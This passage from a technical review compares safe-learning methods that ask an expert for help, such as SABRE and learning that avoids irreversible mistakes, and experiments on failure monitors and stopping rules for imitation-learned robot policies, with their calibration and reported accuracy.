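4. Repeat these steps, widening the set of allowed policies from time to time, and finally train an allowed policy on the real reward.

The robot can visit the top of the stairs without risk because it takes an action there that is safe according to every function. For example, it may be unclear whether moving forward is safe, but turning back is known to be. To ensure that the robot always has a safe action, Bennett and colleagues assume that it starts with one policy known to be always safe. For a cleaning robot, this could be standing still, but a car on a motorway has no such obvious choice.

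Asking about disputed states only when the robot meets them would also be safe, but the robot might rarely go near them and so learn slowly. SABRE seeks them out, which gives a bound on the number of labels. If the class of safety functions contains the true one, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action. Under further conditions on the task and the class, its final policy also comes within ε of the best safe policy with high probability. The number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only as log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least 100 times as many episodes and about three times as many labels.

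Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with five steps and four actions. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, it never took an unsafe action, and it requested labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions while learning. The experiment supports the theory in a case where its main assumption holds, namely that the class of candidate safety functions contains the true one. If the true function is missing, all the candidates may classify a dangerous action as safe, and SABRE will then not request a label for it.

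### Mistakes that cannot be undone

RAVIOLI and SABRE both rely on a task that restarts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that has only one run of T steps, any of which may cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving the run. The learner never sees these probabilities and can only ask an expert, called the mentor, what to do in the current state. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. As T grows, both this regret and the fraction of steps on which the learner asks for help should tend to zero.

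This is impossible in general. Suppose each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk, and the other has a risk that averages 1 in 40,000 and peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section. The learner can't infer anything about one section from what the mentor does in another.

Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 80,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. More generally, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which a learner asks tends to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1.

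Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are not too concentrated in one place, and a stricter condition on the class is enough even if an adversary chooses the states freely. The second is *local generalisation*, which means that if the learner is in state s but takes the action the mentor would take in state s′, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between s and s′.

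The learner then asks two kinds of question. It asks at random steps to learn the mentor's policy, using Hedge to weight the candidates, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks when the mentor has not chosen the learner's intended action in any state close enough to the current one, counting only answers to earlier questions of this second kind. This limits how much harm each mistake can do. In the example above, the second assumption holds but the first does not, because the number of sections, and therefore the VC dimension, must grow with T.

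A useful car must do more than avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also earn a high reward, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) answered this question with essentially the same approach. It measures regret by comparing the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some other definitions measure regret only from the state the learner has reached, so a car in a ditch incurs no further regret if no action can get it out.

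Their proof treats any change in the states that come next as a possible catastrophe. A learner that avoids every such catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor also reaches any set of states with nearly the same probability as the mentor. This result has a similar role to Goel and colleagues' coupling lemma, but it allows small differences at every step. The regret over the run is then at most T + 1 times the catastrophe bound. Since that bound shrinks as T grows, the average regret per step tends to zero.

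The weakness is the number of questions, because the learner has to ask in every region of the state space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this gives about 32,000 questions when n = 1 but about 530,000 when n = 10. In the second case, the share of steps with a question falls to 1 per cent only after 10⁴⁴ steps.

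The learner also has to measure distances between states correctly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. This is hard. For example, if the car's representation of the road places black ice close to wet asphalt, local generalisation fails, and the car brakes as it would on a wet road instead of asking the expert.

### Comparing the assumptions

The table sets these methods beside SeqRejectron.

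| Method | What the expert provides | Restarts | What the learner needs to know | Irreversible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRejectron | Recordings before the run | Yes | A finite class containing the expert's policy | Stops before most of them if the policies are deterministic |
| Cohen and colleagues | An action at any step | No | A prior over a countable class containing the expert's policy, and a suitable α | Keeps very unlikely events unlikely |
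| RAVIOLI | A noisy answer at any step | Yes | A class containing a correct model of the expert's answers | No special protection |
| SABRE | Safety labels between episodes | Yes | A class containing the true safety function, and one safe policy | Never takes an action labelled unsafe by the true function |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | An action at any step | No | A learnable class containing the expert's policy, and distances between states | Limits their total cost relative to the expert |

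Misspecification remains a problem for all of these methods. If every policy in the class ignores the police officer at the junction, the officer's presence will not prompt Cohen and colleagues' learner to ask the expert. The distance check could still trigger a question if the officer makes the state look unfamiliar, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The methods differ more in what they require of the expert. Cohen and colleagues assume that the answer arrives before the car has to act, as do both papers by Plaut and colleagues. No human driver can answer that fast, so the car would have to slow down or ask well before it reaches the difficult state. SABRE avoids the delay by asking between episodes, which it can do only because it already has a safe policy to follow in the meantime.

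The learner in the 2025 paper starts with no recordings. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recordings would remove the need to ask questions across the whole state space and could improve their bounds significantly. A car, for example, would learn to drive on dry roads from the recordings and ask the expert only about ice.

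## How well do stopping rules work in experiments?

At realistic sample sizes, the bounds for SeqRejectron are too weak to show whether a stopping rule will work, so the question needs experiments. Goel and colleagues ran one, a small simulation of a landing spacecraft. Robotics researchers have done many more on failure monitors, programs that run alongside a learned policy and raise an alarm when the task seems to be going wrong.

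### A lunar lander in the wind

LunarLander is a standard simulated task in which a policy fires a craft's engines to land it on a pad. In Goel and colleagues' version, the training environment M has no wind. In N, wind pushes the craft to the right, and the random push at the start of each landing is stronger. The penalty for each step is larger the further the craft is from the pad and the faster it moves or spins. After a crash, every remaining step gets the maximum penalty. Penalties are scaled so that they total at most 1 per landing.

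The expert is a neural network, tuned to land in N, that chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend on the state. Two such policies may never clearly disagree at any single step, so the stopping rule keeps a running total for each validator. At every step it adds the squared Hellinger distance between the validator's action probabilities and the base policy's. The expert takes over when any total exceeds a threshold θ. A step adds 1 if the two policies have no action in common, but only about 0.005 if one fires an engine 50 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent.

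In each of 20 trials, the learner received 30 labelled demonstrations from M and 30 unlabelled test trajectories from N, and used three validators. As θ rose, the share of landings that the learner handed over fell steeply to almost zero in M but much more slowly in N. With fewer handovers in N, the average cost there moved from the expert's towards that of plain behaviour cloning. Goel and colleagues consider θ = 2 suitable. At that threshold, adding validators increased handovers, mainly in N, but the effect soon levelled off.

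Nobody can solve the validator game efficiently for stochastic policies, so Goel and colleagues chose these validators with a greedy heuristic. They used a Bayesian posterior over the network's parameters to sample a pool of policies that roughly fit the demonstrations. They then picked the policy from this pool with the largest total Hellinger distance from the base policy on the test trajectories, and repeated the selection until they had three validators.

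The heuristic chooses policies by how much they disagree, but in the game it matters more how early they disagree. In the earlier example with four icy policies, the heuristic would pick the junction policy first, because that policy disagrees with π₀ on all three trips. But each of the other three policies disagrees earlier on one of the trips, so the junction policy would stop the car too late if the expert followed one of them. The heuristic may also pick validators that resemble one another, which would be another reason why the effect of extra validators levels off. Goel and colleagues suggest that it levels off because the method is not very sensitive to the size of the set.

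Theorem 4.1 guarantees nothing at θ = 2. Its bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's histories up to the stop is 3(θ + η), where η is a tolerance set by the user. At θ = 2 this is more than 6, and the distance is never more than 1. The bound is informative only if θ + η is below one third. The theorem also requires at least 8Z/η test trajectories, where Z grows with the number of validators and with log|Π|. With δ = 0.05 and η below one third, this is more than 900 trajectories even if Π contains only two policies. With 30 demonstrations, the theorem's bound on the stopping rate in M is also far above 1.

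A threshold of 2 is also loose in practice, because the rule may let the lander take two actions that a validator would never take. It is certain to stop the lander only before the third such action.

The evidence is therefore purely empirical, and the experiment compares the validators only with the expert and with plain cloning. Handing over at random would also bring the cost in N closer to the expert's, but it would cause as many handovers in M as in N. The difference in handovers between the two environments therefore shows that the validators respond to the shift, but not that they do so better than a simpler detector. The initial push is stronger in N, so the craft's speed may be unusual from the start, and a rule that only compared speeds with those in the demonstrations might have worked as well.

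### From ensembles to failure monitors

Stopping on disagreement is an old idea in robot learning. The usual version trains an *ensemble*, several networks fitted to the same demonstrations from different random starting points, and treats a wide spread in their actions as a warning. In EnsembleDAgger, the learner could act during training only where the ensemble's actions were close together and close to the expert's. ThriftyDAgger combined the spread with an estimated risk of failure to call on the expert less often.

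Ensembles have become less practical as policies have grown. Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's next movements. Such a model can have billions of parameters, and training and running several of them multiplies the computation required. Most newer monitors are therefore small programs attached to a single policy. At each step, the monitor computes a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

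### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

The usual way to choose the threshold is *conformal calibration*, which uses a set of successful runs. In a simple example from *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the monitor takes the highest score from each of 19 successful runs per task and uses the largest of these as the threshold for that task.

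If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run then exceeds the threshold, causing a false alarm, with a probability of at most 1/20, or 5 per cent. This is the symmetry argument from the validator game, with runs in place of policies. For r calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the r maxima, where k is (r + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 5 per cent, the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum.

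The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 calibration runs that the robot might have produced. A particular set may happen to have low scores, which makes the threshold too low. The probability that a monitor calibrated on 19 runs interrupts more than 10 per cent of successful runs is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5 per cent.

Conformal calibration of this kind limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that assigned each run a random number would meet the same guarantee but catch only about 5 per cent of failures. In selective imitation's terms, the calibration provides something close to completeness but no soundness.

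The guarantee also depends on *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. A dynamics shift breaks this assumption. Even a good trip on ice may be slower and need more corrections than any trip on a dry road. Its scores may be higher than any in the calibration set, and the monitor may interrupt almost every trip. If the shift lowers the scores instead, the monitor may miss more failures.

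Many monitors use a threshold that changes during the run, calculated as the average score of successful runs at each step plus a margin. This helps if some parts of a task always have higher scores, but it assumes that step 50 of a new run corresponds to step 50 of the old ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold instead, because a change in conditions can make the robot work faster or slower. It keeps the same threshold when conditions change, but notes that the guarantee then no longer applies.

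### Monitors that learn only from successes

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine failure-detection scores that need data only from successful runs. Most measure how unfamiliar the situation is. The most consistent score, logpZO, uses a learned transformation that turns familiar observations into approximately Gaussian noise. The score is high if the transformed observation is far from the centre of the Gaussian. *Random network distillation* (RND) trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. It trains only on successful data, so its errors are larger on unfamiliar inputs.

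One of the baselines, STAC, instead measures how inconsistent the robot's plans are from one step to the next. At each step it samples 256 versions of the robot's next few movements and checks how well they match the previous step's samples over the period both cover.

The tests covered four simulated manipulation tasks, with and without a 10-centimetre camera bump partway through, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Random alarms get 50 per cent. Xu and colleagues report an average of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. A monitor at 76 per cent might, for example, catch 70 per cent of failures and interrupt 18 per cent of successes. The reported averages use whichever score did best in each setting, so a single score chosen in advance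 would do somewhat worse.

The scores also differed in speed. In the simulated tasks, STAC usually raised its alarm only after the time a successful run would have taken, which is too late to be useful. It also needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

The real-robot experiments showed how a change in conditions can undermine the threshold. One task was to fold a red towel, and in the shifted version the towel started crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it. The other was to clean up a spill, and the shifted version used a green towel instead of the white and grey ones in the training data. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, most methods did worse, and at times a monitor flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that successful runs under the new conditions also had high scores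 because they were often slow or jerky.

Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions gave better results. But to collect those runs, the robot must first act there without a calibrated monitor, and somebody has to judge which runs succeeded. A selective imitator has no runs of its own from N. It could use video of the expert to calibrate a score that depends only on observations, such as logpZO. But the monitor might then classify ice as normal even if the policy had not learned to drive on it.

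### Recognising failure on new tasks

Unfamiliarity is a poor reason to stop a general-purpose robot, because every new task is unfamiliar. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) addresses this by passing each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards harmless ones such as a change in the scene.

*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network to recognise failure itself. The network's input is the robot model's internal features, the numbers the model computes just before it outputs an action. Plots of these features suggest that failing runs end up in the same region even when the tasks differ, so a monitor trained on failures in some tasks might recognise failures in others. The training data are whole runs labelled as successes or failures, with no record of when the failure happened.

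The simulated experiments used four combinations of robot model and benchmark, with some tasks set aside for testing. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, where 50 per cent is chance. The table gives averages over the four combinations for two versions of SAFE and some of the alternatives.

| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
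| SAFE, simple network | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, recurrent network (LSTM) | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Distance to stored features of past runs | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| RND | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |

On new tasks, SAFE beats the best alternative, which only compares features with those of earlier successes and failures, by about four points. On a real robot with 13 tasks, one version of SAFE again did best and the other came close to the best alternative. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas sampling ten actions makes the robot models take 1.5 to 2.2 times as long.

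But this measure uses the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm that comes after the damage counts as much as one that comes before it. In two of the real-robot failures that *SAFE* describes, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. Such an alarm can still prevent further harm, but in the theory of selective imitation it would be a late stop. In simulation, a comparison with hand-marked failure times suggests that some alarms may come before the failure.

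### Does the alarm come in time?

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted an alarm as a success only if it came no later than the failure. They used Gemini, another AI model, to mark the time of failure in videos of the failed runs. This was the moment when the mistake became apparent or, if there was no clear mistake, when a human operator would have taken over.

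The monitor VLA-TuG reads a robot model's internal features, as SAFE does, but trains only on the part of each failed run before the failure. If a robot drops a bowl, for example, the features recorded afterwards are left out because they show what a dropped bowl looks like, while the monitor needs to detect that the robot is about to drop one. In a comparison of four ways to label failed runs, this one gave the best early detection on LIBERO-X, the larger of the simulated benchmarks tested.

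The next table shows the average share of failures caught in time as the false-alarm rate ranges from 0 to 40 per cent. If alarms were unrelated to failure, this average would be at most about 20 per cent. π₀.₅ and GR00T are robot models, and a "new combination" is a familiar skill with an unfamiliar mix of objects and positions.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE (LSTM), new tasks | STAC, new tasks |
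|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π₀.₅ | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 17.5 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 28.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 28.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | not tested |

VLA-TuG scores highest of the methods tested in four of the six settings with new tasks, and its largest lead over SAFE on LIBERO-X is on entirely new skills. But the drop in score from familiar to new tasks is much bigger than most of the differences between VLA-TuG and SAFE. On the real robot, both methods are only slightly better than random alarms on new tasks.

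Even an alarm that counts as early here may come too late for a guarantee like SeqRejectron's. A robot can depart from what the expert would have done long before the mistake is visible on video. In the simulated LIBERO-X tasks, the monitor also gets a new score only when the robot consults its model, which happens once every eight actions, or 0.4 seconds, whereas SeqRejectron checks before every action.

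Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated the threshold with another method, *Learn then Test*, which checks candidate thresholds against a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. It keeps only the thresholds that pass a statistical test, so that both targets hold with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The calibration data must include failed runs with the time of failure marked. If no threshold passes, the user learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

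In 14 experiments on LIBERO-X, with false-alarm targets of 15 to 50 per cent, the method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 experiments, depending on the target. When it did return one, it met both its false-alarm and detection targets every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86 per cent of cases and the detection target in 57 to 90 per cent.

Ordinary conformal thresholds, which always use the highest score in each run, met the false-alarm target in only 57 to 71 per cent of experiments on familiar tasks. This is roughly as expected, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With 19 calibration runs and a target of 5 per cent, the true false-alarm rate is within the target for about 62 per cent of calibration sets. On new tasks, these thresholds met the target in at most 21 per cent of experiments, because the assumption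 that calibration and test runs come from the same distribution fails there. The comparison somewhat favours Learn then Test, because its percentages leave out the experiments where it returned no threshold, and those may have been the hardest.

With limits on both kinds of error, a user can also work out what share of alarms are correct. Suppose 5 per cent of runs fail, and the monitor catches 60 per cent of those but also interrupts 10 per cent of successful runs. In 1,000 runs it raises 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 24 per cent of its alarms are correct. In Podolinsky and colleagues' experiments, the guaranteed minimum share of correct alarms was 58 to 71 per cent. This minimum would be lower for a policy that rarely fails.

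### Calibrating on deliberate disturbances

If the original conditions are a poor basis for a threshold, researchers can collect runs under altered ones. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) started from SAFE and added runs with distracting objects, clutter or reworded instructions, both to train the monitor and to calibrate its threshold. It then tested the monitor under other changes, including new objects, different lighting and different starting positions for the robot.

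The extra runs improved detection in all four settings, two in simulation and two on a real robot. One measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. Averaged over a range of thresholds, F1 on the real robot rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for the model π₀-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 for the model π₀.

However, a useless monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.73 for the two models, because more than half of the runs failed. The improved monitor's F1 score is slightly better than that for one model and much worse for the other.

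The method also reintroduces an assumption about the shift. Like domain randomisation, it needs the added disturbances to resemble those the robot will meet. Rajaprakash and colleagues claim only that the altered runs approximate deployment better, not that they are exchangeable with the original ones. For example, a car monitor calibrated in rain and fog might give fewer false alarms in sleet, but nobody has shown how well it would work on ice.

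### Do policies trained alike disagree where they should?

SeqRejectron searches for validators that disagree with the base policy on the test trajectories. Training an ordinary ensemble does not push its members to disagree. In the slipperiness example, the expert kept going at 0.2 and braked at 0.7. Suppose five learners each set their threshold at 0.45, halfway between the two recordings. All five then brake at 0.5, although the recordings do not show what the expert would do there.

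Neural networks are less predictable than this, but ensemble members with the same architecture and the same data may still extrapolate in the same way. They can also disagree when there is no danger, as with the two equally safe ways round the pothole.

Direct evidence on ensembles is scarce in these robot studies. The surgical-robot study uses disagreement among three policies as a baseline, but the main comparisons by Xu and colleagues, *SAFE*, and Podolinsky and colleagues include no ensemble of separately trained policies. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out because they require more computation and because RND had beaten them in earlier work. That result may not carry over to new tasks, where RND averaged 66.0 in *SAFE*'s tests, below the 70.8 for variation among actions sampled from a single policy.

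Methods that sample several actions provide some indirect evidence in favour of disagreement. Variation among the sampled actions was a weaker signal than most of the learned scores on familiar tasks, but its performance dropped by only half a point on new ones, while logpZO and RND each dropped by almost nine. In two of SAFE's four simulated settings, a method that samples several actions performed best on new tasks. This makes sense if a learned score partly memorises its training tasks, since a measure of inconsistency has less to memorise.

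But variation within one policy differs from disagreement between policies. An expert who tosses a coin at a fork takes different actions even if the demonstrations determine the probabilities exactly. A policy can also be consistently wrong. In two of SAFE's simulated examples, the robot missed its grasp and then tried to place an object it wasn't holding. When Podolinsky and colleagues counted only timely alarms, STAC scored between 17.5 and 36.4 on new tasks, which was no better than chance in some settings.

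The lunar lander experiment offers the closest support for using separate policies. Three policies that roughly fit the same windless demonstrations disagreed with the base policy much more often in the wind. But Goel and colleagues had picked those three from a larger pool because they disagreed on the test trajectories, so the result is stronger evidence for searching for policies that disagree than for training a few networks and relying on them to differ.

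A more direct test would measure how often the base policy departs from the expert before any member of the ensemble disagrees with it. This would be easy in a simulator such as LunarLander, where experimenters can compute the expert's action probabilities in every state, even though the learner never receives them. Repeating the test with validators picked by search would show how many of the late stops disappear.
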